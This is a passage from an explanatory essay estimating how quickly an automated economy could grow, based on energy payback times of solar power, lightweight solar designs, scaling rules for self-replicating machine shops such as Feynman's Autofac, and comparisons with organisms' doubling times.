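| Older recipes for all comparable goods, better management and shorter-lived capital | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

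Using more labour per machine and returning to older recipes are largely the same change, so Binder never adds them together. Shorter-lived capital may overlap with older recipes too. If plants in 1947 needed less capital partly because their equipment was simpler and cheaper, there would be less left to gain from making it cheaper still. Binder applies the same design ceilings to every year. The estimate of the management gap also comes from modern plants, and Binder doesn't know whether the gap was larger or smaller in earlier decades.

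The lower half of Binder's range therefore has better support than the upper half. Removing offices and similar costs, and using older methods for goods that have changed little, is enough to reach a rate of 1.12. Any faster rate depends on at least one parameter that nobody has measured over the relevant range, and no combination in the table reaches 2. However, these figures ignore the savings from producing at greater volume, which would raise the rates. Binder points out that estimates based on 2017 methods have the same omission.

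Scarcer fuel could lower the whole range of growth rates, but Binder has not recalculated its effect for the redesigned economy. If switching to nuclear or solar power cut the growth rate by about 40%, as it does in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a rate of 1 to 2 a year would become roughly 0.6 to 1.2, and the economy would double every 7 to 14 months. The slowdown might be smaller if builders could also make power plants cheaper and less durable.

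## Energy payback times

Without fossil fuels, a machine economy has to build new power plants with energy from the plants it already has. How fast it can add them depends on energy payback time, the time a power system takes to deliver the energy spent building it. Solar panels now take about a year. The fourth part of Binder's series on growth rates (2026) describes a much lighter solar power system that would take about ten days, although some of its components are untried.

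### How payback time limits growth

Embodied energy is all the energy used to make a product from raw materials, including the energy suppliers use. If a panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and delivers 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days.

With a payback time of T years, adding 1 MJ of yearly output takes T MJ of energy, so the growth equation for capital also works for energy:

g = f/T − d

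Here f is the share of its energy that an economy puts into building power systems, and d is the share of those systems that wears out each year. Since f can't exceed 1, g can't exceed 1/T. Growth also leaves less energy for other uses. With a payback time of one year, an economy growing at 0.5 a year must put at least half its energy into new power systems.

An industry can break this limit for a while by taking energy from elsewhere. J. M. Pearce warned in a 2009 paper, quoted in No Tech Magazine's *Energy cannibalism* (2012), that a renewable energy industry stops reducing emissions if it grows faster than 1/T. Above that rate, making new equipment takes more energy than the installed equipment delivers. The world's solar industry was probably in that position until about 2012.

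*Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) puts the energy payback time of solar panels at about a year and the growth of the solar market at about 27% a year. If installed capacity grows at the same pace, building new panels takes about a quarter of the energy that existing ones deliver. The payback time is therefore well below the limit at which new panels would take all of that energy.

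### Why a high energy return does not mean fast doubling

Many studies instead report energy return on investment, which is the energy a system delivers over its lifetime divided by the energy people put into building and running it. Almost all the investment in a solar panel comes before it starts working, so its return is its lifetime divided by its payback time. A panel that pays back in one year and lasts 30 years has a return of 30.

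A longer life raises the return but, as with the $100,000 machine in the previous section, adds almost nothing to growth. If panels work steadily for L years and then fail, the maximum growth rate satisfies:

gT = 1 − exp(−gL)

The last term is the share of all panels ever built that have already failed. At high growth rates it is close to zero. The designs in this table are illustrative.

| Design | Payback time | Lifetime | Energy return | Maximum growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
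|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durable panel | 1 year | 30 years | 30 | 1.0 | 8.3 months |
| The same panel, lasting twice as long | 1 year | 60 years | 60 | 1.0 | 8.3 months |
| Lighter, short-lived panel | 6 months | 5 years | 10 | 2.0 | 4.2 months |

The short-lived panel has the lowest return of the three but allows growth twice as fast.

### Two payback times for one panel

Published payback times depend on how analysts compare electricity with fuel. Primary energy is the energy in raw sources such as coal or uranium. If power stations turn 30% of it into electricity, 1 MJ of electricity takes about 3.3 MJ of primary energy.

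The International Energy Agency's photovoltaics research programme, PVPS, published *Methodological Guidelines on Net Energy Analysis of Photovoltaic Electricity* in 2021. The guidelines include an example of a ground-mounted silicon system that lasts 30 years. Each square metre takes 3,130 MJ of primary energy and each year delivers about 880 MJ of electricity.

Dividing one number by the other gives a payback time of 3.6 years and a return of 8.5. But if each megajoule of electricity counts as the 3.3 MJ of primary energy that the grid would have used to produce it, the payback time is 1.1 years and the return is 28. Most published payback times use this convention, so they depend on the grid's efficiency as well as on the panel. On a grid that turned 60% of its primary energy into electricity, the same panel would have a payback time of 2.1 years.

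For an economy that runs only on solar electricity, the energy payback time depends on how much electricity and how much fuel manufacturers use. If they used only electricity to make the panel, the 3,130 MJ of primary energy would correspond to 940 MJ of electricity, which the panel delivers in 1.1 years. If they used only fuel, and electricity had to replace it megajoule for megajoule, payback would take 3.6 years. Factories use both, so the usual figures are near the short end of this range.

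### What power systems take now

*Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV systems* (Stucki, Götz and colleagues, 2024) estimates energy payback times for rooftop solar systems in Europe. Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems publishes similar estimates in *Recent Facts about Photovoltaics in Germany* (2025), and pv magazine reported the institute's comparison of countries in *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021).

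| Solar system | Location | Payback time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadmium telluride, rooftop | Europe | 0.8 years | Stucki and colleagues |
| Monocrystalline silicon, rooftop | Europe | 1.0 years | Stucki and colleagues |
| Monocrystalline silicon | Germany | Under 1.3 years | Fraunhofer ISE |
| Monocrystalline silicon, rooftop | India | 0.44 years | pv magazine |
| Monocrystalline silicon, rooftop | Canada | 1.42 years | pv magazine |

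The energy payback time for the same kind of solar panel is three times as long in Canada as in India. The difference in sunlight probably explains only part of this. According to pv Europe, Fraunhofer converts electricity into equivalent primary energy, which gives shorter payback times for countries whose power stations waste more fuel.

Newer panels may have shorter energy payback times. *Life Cycle Inventories of Photovoltaic Systems* (Götz, Deuber and colleagues, 2026) updates the underlying data with assessments of 83 factories. Using the new data, *Life Cycle Inventories and Analysis of PV Systems* (Stucki, 2026) estimates that rooftop solar power in Central Europe emits 19.7 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, compared with 35.8 grams in the 2024 study. But some of the assumptions also changed, and emissions can fall because factories use cleaner electricity, even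 if making the panels takes just as much energy.

Emissions also give a rough estimate of payback times for other energy sources. Stucki gives 14.1 grams per kilowatt-hour for wind. If embodied energy is proportional to emissions and a turbine lasts 20 to 25 years, its payback time is 50–60% of a solar panel's. Hydropower emits only 4.6 grams per kilowatt-hour, but the payback time of a dam that lasts 80 years would still be about 60% of a panel's. Binder considers both sources too limited in scale for a much larger economy.

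Coal is the clearest example of why return is a poor guide to growth. In an example from IEA PVPS, coal power has a return of 12, less than half the 28 for solar. Yet nearly all the energy invested goes into mining and delivering coal while the plant runs. Building, operating and dismantling the power station takes only 0.11 MJ for every 8.6 MJ of electricity. If the station lasts 40 years, it repays that energy in about two months, after subtracting the energy used for mining. The true payback time is slightly longer, since some of the mining energy goes into building mines. Neither the return nor the payback time accounts for coal running out.

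All the solar figures leave out long transmission lines and storage, which a machine economy would need. They exclude the lines because they measure electricity where the system connects to the grid. IEA PVPS advises analysts to assess storage for a whole grid instead of adding it to each power source. The figures also spread the energy used to build each factory over many years of production. In the 2026 data that Stucki presents, a square metre of one common type of solar cell accounts for only about one 160-millionth of a cell factory. As with the price of a robot, that share would be much larger in a fast-growing economy.

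### What happens when today's economy runs on solar power

Input-output tables can include these factories. Binder uses the tables to calculate each sector's payback time, which is how long the sector's capital takes to produce the amount of the sector's own product that was used to build it. For steel, that amount includes the steel in the mill and the steel that suppliers used to make the mill's machines. Each sector's payback time sets an upper limit on how fast the whole economy can grow, because the calculation ignores the other products the sector needs.

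The table assumes robot labour and emergency utilisation and leaves out everything that only people need. In the last column, electricity replaces all fossil fuels and comes from utility-scale solar panels.

| Sector | Payback time with today's energy | Payback time with solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
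| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| **Maximum growth rate of the economy** | **1.15 per year** | **0.48 per year** |

Switching to solar power lengthens the economy's doubling time from 7 months to 17. These figures appear to leave out lags. An average lag of four months would lower the growth rate behind the 7-month doubling time from 1.15 per year to about 0.86, close to the 0.88 that Binder's previous paper found for the same methods.

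Electric power now pays back in only 30 days, partly because builders get much of their energy directly from oil and gas, which the calculation counts in another sector. In the solar economy, all that energy has to come from electricity, and solar panels need a lot of capital for the power they deliver. The 1.6-year result falls between the 1.1 and 3.6 years in the IEA PVPS example, as it should if manufacturers use both fuel and electricity.

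Power alone then limits growth to 0.64 a year, a doubling time of 13 months, however quickly the economy can make everything else. This is well below the 1 to 2 a year that Binder expects from a redesigned economy. *The AI Industrial Explosion* implied that solar power would cut growth by about 40%, but here the cut is almost 60%, and it would be larger for an economy that could otherwise grow faster. To grow at 1 a year or more without fossil fuels, an economy would need power systems that take much less energy to build than today's panels.

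### How much energy materials must take

One way to reduce embodied energy is to make the same materials more efficiently. The second law of thermodynamics sets a minimum energy, called the Gibbs free energy of synthesis, for turning raw materials from the Earth's crust and atmosphere into a finished material.

| Material | Energy with current processes (MJ per kg) | Thermodynamic floor (MJ per kg) |
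|---|---|---|
| Steel | 13 | 6.6 |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Copper | 37 | Below zero |
| Silicon for power electronics | 66 | 8 |
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |

The theoretical minimum energy needed to extract copper from its ore is below zero because the ore contains sulphur, which releases more energy as it turns into sulphuric acid than it takes to free the metal. But producers must crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, so this low minimum helps little in practice.

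Better processes are therefore unlikely to save much energy. The best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio. Getting closer usually requires extra equipment, such as more stages of heat recovery, which takes energy to build. Making some other materials takes far more than the minimum energy, but the processes are still hard to improve. Titanium producers, for example, still use an energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace it has failed.

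Using less material could save much more. The glass on a typical silicon panel is 3.2 mm thick and weighs about 8 kg per square metre. Binder's design for a whole panel weighs 0.1 kg per square metre.

### A solar system built to last one year

A solar panel needs glass and a frame to survive decades outdoors, but one that lasts a year is durable enough if the economy doubles every few weeks or months. Binder's panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which machines would unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. It contains two layers of perovskite, one to capture visible light and the other to capture near-infrared. Perovskite is a type of crystal that absorbs light so strongly that each layer can be half a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

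In a sunny place, sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre over day and night. The film would convert a quarter of it to electricity under test conditions and lose a fifth of that to dust, heat and wiring, leaving 40 watts. Making the film, its local cables and its voltage converter would take about 6 MJ per square metre. The system in the IEA PVPS example receives about the same sunlight and takes 3,130 MJ, though that figure covers 30 years of operation.

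An economy also needs power at night and away from the solar field. Binder's main case stores energy in iron-air batteries and sends it 1,000 km.

| Part of the system | Payback time with current processes | Payback time at the thermodynamic floor |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 1.8 days | 0.5 days |
| Cables, converters and 1,000 km of transmission | 6.6 days | 2.3 days |
| Storage | 2.0 days | 0.6 days |
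| **Total** | **10.4 days** | **3.4 days** |

Iron-air batteries turn iron ore into metallic iron when they charge and let it rust when they discharge. They lose about 45% of the energy put into them, compared with 10–15% for lithium-ion batteries. But lithium-ion batteries need about ten times as much manufactured material for the same storage, and iron ore takes almost no energy to obtain.

Transmission lines, with aluminium conductors on steel towers, take more energy to build than the panels and batteries together. The payback time would fall to 4.3 days if the factories stood next to the solar field and rise to 28 days if they were 3,000 km away. Over long distances, batteries can reduce the total energy needed to build the system. Without them, the line has to carry the full midday output and is idle at night, so it needs about 2.5 times as much conductor for the same average power.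 A 1,000 km system without batteries would have a payback time of 12.3 days.

The main design would return about 35 times its embodied energy over its one-year life. That is not much more than the 28 times in the IEA PVPS example, even though its payback time is less than a thirtieth as long.

Binder estimates that fossil fuels and nuclear power could also reach payback times of days or weeks at their physical limits. But fossil fuels run out and emit carbon dioxide, and nuclear plants take a long time to build.

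### Counting the factories

The 10.4 days cover the energy used for materials, manufacturing and installation, but not the energy used to build the smelters and factories. Binder measures this energy by each factory's breakeven time, which is how long the factory must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy used to build it.

An aluminium smelting cell is the largest item. A cell built to last a year would take about 2.6 million MJ to make. It would produce 810 tonnes of aluminium a year with an embodied energy of 62 million MJ, so it would break even after 16 days. A factory for power electronics would take 151 days to break even.

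If the economy grows at rate g, the average age of its factories is 1/g, so builders can spread a factory's energy cost over only that much production. For a process that adds t days to the direct payback time and uses a factory with a breakeven time of b days, the factory adds another t × b × g days. Aluminium smelting accounts for 3 of the 10.4 days. The sum of t × b over all 36 processes is 154, with time measured in days. Since the growth rate is at most one over the total payback time:

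1/g = 10.4 + 154g

The solution is g = 0.054 per day, or about 20 per year. The total payback time is then 18.7 days, of which factories account for 8.3, and the doubling time is 13 days.

Delays lengthen it to 16 days. Making and installing the solar equipment takes only a few days on average, including the wait until sunrise for fields finished at sunset. Most factories would take two to three weeks to build, and the hottest ones up to five weeks because of their furnace linings.

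| Design | Direct payback time | Doubling time with factories | Doubling time with factories and lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to factories, no storage | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Next to factories, with storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km away, no storage | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km away, with storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

Factories matter most for the lightest designs. The system with neither storage nor transmission has a direct payback time of 1.7 days but takes four times as long to double, even before counting lags. More efficient materials would help less than the payback times suggest. If the main design reached the thermodynamic floor and breakeven times stayed the same, its direct payback time would fall by two-thirds, but its doubling time would fall by only about half, from 13 days to about 6.

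The 16 days include no time for materials to wait between steps. Even if transport and waiting took up to 12 days at every link in the supply chain, all four designs would still have doubling times of about a month or less.

### How much the design depends on untried parts

Nobody makes perovskite tandem panels on a large scale. Laboratory cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency, but the design needs 25% from a cheap film that survives outdoors. The batteries rely on a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours, and a year of service is 8,760 hours.

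Neither problem seems to invalidate the estimate. A simpler catalyst would lower the battery's efficiency from about 55% to 50%. If the panels took ten times as much energy to make as Binder estimates, the direct payback time would rise from 10.4 days to 26. The panels might not need to last a year. If they failed after three months in an economy that doubled every 16 days, only about 2% of all the panels built so far would have failed at any given time. A film that tore in the first storm would be a more serious problem, and only outdoor trials can rule that out.

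The size of the factories is harder to check. Binder developed the solar design with help from Claude, which also worked out the lightest factory for each process and estimated its build time. Binder warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously, but expects errors to matter less because the energy is spread over many materials. If every component took three times as much energy and every factory took three times as long to break even, the doubling time before lags would triple to 39 days.

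Binder compared the ten most important processes with similar industries in the 2017 tables. Most of the proposed factories need between one-sixth of today's capital and about the same amount. The exception is trucking, which needs one-nineteenth in the design, mainly because its trucks would run around the clock. If the system used today's factories throughout, it would double in 32 days instead of 13. This supports the claim that doubling could take weeks, but the comparison tests only the factories and assumes the thin panels and light batteries.

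Such growth could not continue for long. Supplying 18 terawatts, roughly the world's present energy use, would take at least 450,000 square kilometres of film, an area the size of Sweden. If that area doubled every 16 days, it would cover all the land on Earth in about four and a half months. At about 100 terawatts, 40 days after reaching 18, the perovskite would require more caesium and iodine than known reserves contain. Seawater could supply more iodine, and Binder thinks designs without caesium should be possible.

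### What fast solar power would do for the whole economy

A solar power system that doubles in 16 days would remove only the energy limit on growth. If energy were free, the maximum growth rate with current methods would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, a doubling time of five and a half months. Machine tools, steel and other capital goods would then limit growth. Even the machine-tool sector alone, with its payback time of 29 days, would need at least 20 days to double.

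Light solar power is therefore most valuable as a replacement for fossil fuels. In an economy that uses today's methods for everything else, it could cut the doubling time from 17 months to about six. To double as quickly as its power supply, that economy would have to make the rest of its capital about ten times faster.

Binder thinks mining and smelting probably would not prevent this. Robots, vehicles and computer chips are more doubtful because they need long supply chains and precise manufacturing. Binder does not estimate how quickly an economy could reproduce them. A limit on energy use is easier to calculate because it depends mainly on how much material a system contains and how much energy each kilogram takes. No similar calculation exists for a robot's gearbox or the machines that cut its gears.

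## Size, weight and speed, from factories to organisms

A cruder calculation can cover complicated machines such as gear cutters, because it uses only their weight. It assumes that a factory that produces its own weight in products every three months could copy itself about that often. Small machines and small organisms usually produce their own weight faster than large ones, which is one of the main reasons some authors think doubling could eventually take weeks or days.

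### How long a machine shop takes to make its own weight

A factory that weighs M kilograms and makes R kilograms of products a year takes M/R years to produce its own weight. If its products were more factories of the same kind, M/R would be its payback time.

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), a survey of self-copying devices, Freitas and Merkle think a typical machine shop or industrial park might replicate in months to a year. According to the same book, Merchant was writing about fully automatic factories in the early 1970s. Others have measured factories' potential output by weight. Todd used weight to convert the world's car production into robots, as described earlier. In *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, Freitas imagines a 10 kg desktop factory that would make 1 kg of products an hour, and so its own weight in ten hours.

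Carl Feynman (2024), in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, describes an ordinary machine shop whose lathes, mills and other tools weigh 6,250 kg and fill 125 cubic metres. Feynman estimated the labour needed to build them by subtracting the cost of the steel from their price and treating the rest as wages. This came to about a year of one machinist's time, and a professional machinist gave a similar figure. At 2,000 working hours a year, one machinist would produce about 3 kg of finished machinery an hour.

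A robot could work all 168 hours of the week instead of 40, which would cut the year to about three months. Feynman then doubles the time because the robot would be clumsier than a person. The shop would take about six months to make its own weight in machine tools.

### Why the whole economy takes longer

A machine shop's products are at least similar to its own equipment, but a car plant makes cars, which can't be used to build a stamping press or a factory roof. The time a car plant takes to produce its own weight is therefore not the time it would take to copy itself. At 0.1 cars per square foot a year and 1,500 kg per car, the figures used earlier for converting car factories, a plant produces about 1.6 tonnes of cars a year per square metre of floor. If the building and its machines weigh one tonne per square metre, an illustrative figure, the plant produces its own weight in about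 seven and a half months.

The assembly plant also does only part of the work of making a car. MIT Technology Review's *Tesla's Next Broken Promise* notes that supplier plants provide the 10,000 or more components in a typical vehicle. To double car production, an economy would have to copy those plants too, along with the steelworks, mines and power stations that supply them. If together these weighed four times as much per car as the assembly plant, the whole chain would take just over three years to produce its own weight in cars.

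Measuring by weight also counts a kilogram of concrete the same as a kilogram of gearbox. For example, the aluminium smelting cell in Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* weighs about 200 tonnes and makes 810 tonnes of aluminium a year, so it produces its own weight in three months. But its concrete foundation accounts for 43% of the weight and only 3% of the energy needed to build the cell. The cell's energy breakeven time, given earlier, is only 16 days, and it could replace the 4.3 tonnes of aluminium it contains in two days. None of these figures is a doubling time, because a smelter cannot make its own carbon blocks, steel shell or concrete.

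Binder's input-output calculation, which counts the rest of the chain, shows roughly how large the error is. In 19 days, American machine shops could do as much machine-shop work as went into building and equipping them. The equivalent time for the whole economy, calculated with the same methods, is about 17 times as long.

### Why smaller machines work faster

If a milling machine is shrunk to one-fifth of its size in every direction and its cutting edge moves at the same speed, it removes metal at 1/25 of the original rate, because each cut is a fifth as wide and a fifth as deep. But a part shrunk in the same way contains only 1/125 as much metal, so the machine finishes it in a fifth of the time.

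The cutting edge of a smaller wheel can move as fast as that of a larger one because the stress in a spinning wheel depends on its rim speed and the density of its material, not on its diameter. A wheel one-fifth as wide can therefore make five times as many turns a minute without breaking.

| Quantity | Change with length L | At one-fifth size |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of moving parts | None | Same |
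| Time for each operation | L | 1/5 |
| Cutting force needed | L² | 1/25 |
| Weight of the machine | L³ | 1/125 |
| Output in kilograms per hour | L² | 1/25 |
| Output per kilogram of machine | 1/L | 5 times |

The time a machine takes to produce its own weight is therefore proportional to its length, or to the cube root of its weight. Freitas and Merkle expect assembly time to follow roughly the same rule, since a smaller machine's arms move shorter distances.

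The rule does not require anything to move quickly. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells and takes up to 200 steps a second. Each step is about 8 millionths of a millimetre long, so kinesin travels less than 2 thousandths of a millimetre a second.

Several processes do not follow the rule:

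- **Electric motors.** At the same current density, a motor one-fifth the size produces 1/125 of the force, but the machine still needs 1/25. The motor must be larger in proportion or carry more current, which small motors can do to some extent because they cool more easily.
- **Ovens and furnaces.** With walls a fifth as thick, an oven one-fifth the size loses heat 25 times as fast relative to the heat it holds.
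- **Chemical reactions.** A small block of concrete takes about as long to cure as a large one.

Power is another limit, because a machine that processes five times as much material per kilogram of its own weight also uses about five times as much power per kilogram. Small machines lose the resulting heat easily when they are spread out, but a large pile of them can lose it only through its surface.

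In 1996 Freitas conjectured informally that a replicator works best when the parts it receives are about the same size as the parts it is made of. A robot made of centimetre-sized parts would lose time if it had to assemble them from millimetre-sized pieces or cut them from large blocks. This suggests that a small machine's speed depends partly on someone else preparing its materials.

### Feynman's Autofac

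Feynman applies the scaling rule to the machine shop. Shrinking the shop fivefold in each dimension reduces its volume from 125 cubic metres to one and its mass from 6,250 kg to 50 kg. The result, called an Autofac, is a metal shed containing a two-armed robot 30 cm tall, a mill, a lathe, a grinder, a small oven and tools for drawing wire, rolling sheet metal and winding motors. AI in a distant data centre controls it.

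To make a copy, the Autofac takes in a 60 kg package of steel castings, electronics and other parts. It builds a second shed against its own back door, then fills the new shed with machines. The process leaves about 10 kg of metal scrap and used lubricant.

The replication time comes from one multiplication:

1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 years, or about five weeks

The factor of one-fifth accounts for size, one-quarter for working around the clock, and 2 for clumsiness. Feynman warns that the result could be too short if toolmakers rely on some highly productive machine that the design leaves out.

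Each Autofac could make at least seven copies before wearing out. Even if every machine stopped after exactly seven, the number ever built would grow 1.99-fold every five weeks, compared with twofold if the machines lasted forever.

The extra speed soon makes up for the small size. Suppose one Autofac, which replicates in 5 weeks, and one full-sized robot machine shop, which replicates in 25 weeks, start at the same time. The shop weighs 125 times as much, but the total weight of the Autofacs overtakes that of the shops after about 44 weeks. After two years, by Feynman's figures, there would be 50,000 tonnes of Autofacs and 100 tonnes of machine shops. After three years, there would be a billion Autofacs.

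Feynman proposes putting the Autofacs on Baffin Island, a cold and windy part of the Canadian Arctic with iron ore and few people. At first, people would supply electricity, steel and about a kilogram of other parts for each new machine. Later, the Autofacs would build windmills and steel mills, and people would need to supply only the other parts.

Those additions make the replicating unit much larger than a one-metre shed. Small amounts of molten steel cool too quickly, and Feynman guesses that a batch has to be at least a cubic metre. A mill making five such batches a day could supply 15,000 Autofacs. A system that makes its own steel therefore needs about 750 tonnes of Autofacs to use its mill at full capacity.

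Electricity is a more serious problem for the five-week estimate. Each Autofac uses 3 kW continuously, or about 180 MJ per kilogram of new machine, many times the energy needed to make the steel. Once the Autofacs depend on their own windmills, the windmills have to multiply as fast as the Autofacs. If a wind turbine's energy payback time is 50–60% of a solar panel's, as estimated earlier, today's turbines could not double in less than four to five months. Feynman had met a similar problem with an earlier idea for a self-copying, wind-powered boat, which failed because the energy sums did not work out.

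Lighter windmills might shorten that time. A small windmill should produce more power per kilogram than a large one of the same shape, because weight rises with the cube of height and output rises more slowly. The area swept by the blades rises with the square of height, and stronger winds higher up increase the exponent for output to about 2.4. Feynman suggests that many Autofacs share one giant windmill, on the grounds that output rises with the fifth power of height, but this probably wouldn't shorten the time.

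### Precision, electronics and the value of small products

A smaller machine has to be made more precisely. A part that can be 0.025 mm too wide in a normal lathe can be only 0.005 mm too wide in the Autofac. Feynman stopped at a fivefold reduction because a smaller shop would need watchmakers' techniques.

Errors could also accumulate from one generation to the next. Making a billion machines takes 30 doublings, and if errors grew by 10% with each doubling, they would end up 17 times as large. Machinists have a known solution, which is to make tools more accurate than the ones they started with, for example by scraping three metal plates against each other in turn until all three are flat. The Autofac would have to spend some of its five weeks on such work.

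Several readers thought Feynman had underestimated the electronics and other imported parts. These parts make up about 2% of the weight, but one reader argued that the work they take is a better measure than weight, and that steel is the easy part. Doubling the number of Autofacs also requires doubling the deliveries of chips, motor controllers and sensors, so the five-week replication time covers only the metalwork.

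The same reader expected a billion Autofacs to be worth far less than they seem. Feynman equates them with about a third of the world's industrial capacity, which is roughly right by weight but much too high by value. They could process about 500 million tonnes of steel a year, more than a quarter of world production, but an economy also needs chips, chemicals, plastics and medicines.

Small size adds to the problem because the market for tiny metal parts is limited. Feynman answers that Autofacs can build somewhat larger Autofacs, which can build still larger ones. Because replication time is proportional to size, the fastest plan is to multiply at the smallest size and build full-sized machines only at the end. This seems sound for metalwork, although each increase in size takes longer than the one before.

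Another reader asked why the unit should be so small when ships could carry a network of factories 1,000 times the size. A larger network could include better materials, such as carbide for cutting tools. Feynman replied that speed matters more than efficiency. But carbide usually cuts steel several times faster than hardened steel does, so giving it up could cancel much of the fivefold gain from shrinking. Feynman's starting figure of one year also comes from the prices of machines made with modern tools.

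Automated machining also still needs people. An engineer who replied to Feynman had worked at a company that spent more than a decade trying to remove people from production. Its machines often ran unattended for six hours or more, but workers still replaced worn cutting edges once or twice a shift, spent 30 to 60 minutes afterwards getting dimensions right, and sometimes cleared tangled metal shavings every 15 minutes. The engineer estimated that a system able to make almost any metal part would take 100 to 1,000 years of work by excellent engineers, and that a system able to make everything it needs would take much more.

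Sufficiently capable AI could do that engineering and handle the interruptions, but Feynman's 2024 design relied on weaker AI that would ask people for help. The number of questions per machine would then have to fall as fast as the number of machines grew, which Feynman called "a hope and only a hope".

### Replication time and body weight

Organisms also replicate more slowly as they get larger. Freitas and Merkle plotted replication time against weight for 126 species and nine artificial systems, some of them only proposed. The weights span nearly 20 orders of magnitude, and the trend line is:

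t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)

Here t is in seconds and M is in kilograms. The formula gives 53 minutes for a bacterium weighing 10⁻¹⁵ kg and five months for a 300-gram rat.

The own-weight argument helps explain the exponent. An animal's energy use rises roughly with the three-quarter power of its weight, M, because its blood vessels and other supply networks have to reach every part of a larger body. If growth uses a constant share of that energy, the time the animal takes to produce its own weight is proportional to M/M^(3/4), or M^(1/4).

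Machines do not need such networks, and Freitas and Merkle note that engines and electric motors follow the cube root of weight instead. The choice of rule makes only a modest difference for the Autofac. Reducing the weight of a machine shop 125-fold shortens its replication time from 25 weeks to 5 under the cube-root rule and to 7.5 under the quarter-power rule.

The formula's absolute times fit machines less well.

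| Machine | Weight | Time from the formula | Designers' or authors' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autofac | 50 kg | 1.5 years | 5 weeks |
| 3D printer for solid parts | 200–500 kg | 2–3 years | 1–3 months |
| Machine shop run by a robot | 6,250 kg | 5 years | 6 months |
| NASA's design for a lunar factory | 100 tonnes | 10 years | 1 year |

Freitas and Merkle describe the lunar factory as close to the trend line. A tenfold difference looks small on a chart that covers 20 orders of magnitude, but it separates a doubling time of a year from one of a decade. The formula could overestimate how long machines take to replicate, or the designers could be too optimistic. The printers and the Autofac also receive manufactured materials, so much of the work is already done.

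Only nine of the systems in the data are artificial, so the line mostly describes living things. Freitas and Merkle say that nobody has established whether the same law applies to machines. Replication time also depends on how many parts a device has, how much processing its materials need and how much of its control happens outside it. A small LEGO robot in their data replicates far faster than its weight predicts because it only has to assemble a few finished pieces.

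Freitas and Merkle doubted that large replicators would ever be profitable. A millionfold expansion takes 20 doublings, or up to 20 years at one doubling a year. Investors would have to pay skilled operators throughout that time, while the original design went out of date. AI would remove the cost of the operators. Obsolescence would remain a risk, though a factory under AI control could switch to a better design between generations.

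### From organisms to machines

In *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, the researcher Carl Shulman uses organisms to argue that robots doubling in months would not be near the technological limit. Forethought, also drawing on biology, estimates that robots might eventually double in days or weeks. In the table below, the figure for bacteria comes from Shulman, and those for flies and rats come from Forethought. Estimates of the doubling time of the fastest organisms that live on sunlight range from a couple of hours, in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, to Shulman's one day.

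| Organism | Doubling time in good conditions | What it lives on |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest bacteria | 20–60 minutes | Ready-made food |
| Fastest cyanobacteria and microalgae | 2 hours to 1 day | Sunlight, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals |
| Duckweed, a small floating plant | 1.3–4.5 days | Sunlight, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals |
| Fruit flies | Days | Yeast and fruit |
| Rats | About 6 weeks | Grain and other food |

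The rat's six weeks is shorter than the five months from the formula partly because a rat has many young in each litter.

The strongest part of the argument is that organisms prove fast replication is physically possible. A reader of Forethought's note pointed out that plants such as duckweed can double in a day or two, so no law of physics requires a solar collector to take a year to capture as much energy as it took to build.

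Many of the organisms that double fastest start with materials that have already been through most of the necessary processing. A bacterium in a laboratory flask absorbs sugars and often amino acids, the building blocks of its proteins. The equivalent for a machine would be finding motors and steel beams lying on the ground. Flies and rats double more slowly than bacteria, but their doubling times also depend on food that plants have already made.

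This objection doesn't apply to algae and duckweed, which build themselves from simple chemicals, but their materials are much easier to obtain than a machine's. The carbon comes from air or water, and the minerals are already dissolved. Fresh duckweed is also over 90% water, so a kilogram of it stores only about 1 MJ of chemical energy. Steel takes 13 MJ per kilogram to make, and producers have to dig up and crush the ore first.

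No organism refines metals or makes computer chips. Binder points out that algae cannot generate electricity, form stable large structures or send energy over long distances. An economy could grow a lot of algae in a week without adding any trucks, furnaces or power lines.

Forethought replies that fast replicators could multiply first and later switch to building progressively more complex machines, until they could make everything in a modern economy. It prefers fruit flies and rats to bacteria as examples because animals with brains can carry out complicated behaviour. But it also allows for AI to direct the replicators from outside, in which case they would hardly need brains. It is less clear whether something that replicates like an insect could build a furnace. If it could not, the time spent making the intermediate machines would count towards the economy's doubling time.

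Brains are only a partial model for computers. Shulman notes that animals grow large amounts of computing tissue quickly, but every brain has different connections, so nobody can copy a trained mind into a new one. A chip, however, can run an existing AI as soon as it is connected.

The doubling times in the table also assume peak growth rates. At one doubling every 20 minutes, the descendants of a single bacterium would weigh a trillion tonnes after 33 hours, but bacteria run out of food or poison their surroundings long before that. Over long periods, most wild populations barely grow. Shulman accepts that someone has to provide the ideal conditions, and that the equipment needed to do so may reproduce more slowly than the organisms. For a machine economy, that equipment would include mines, power supplies and cooling.

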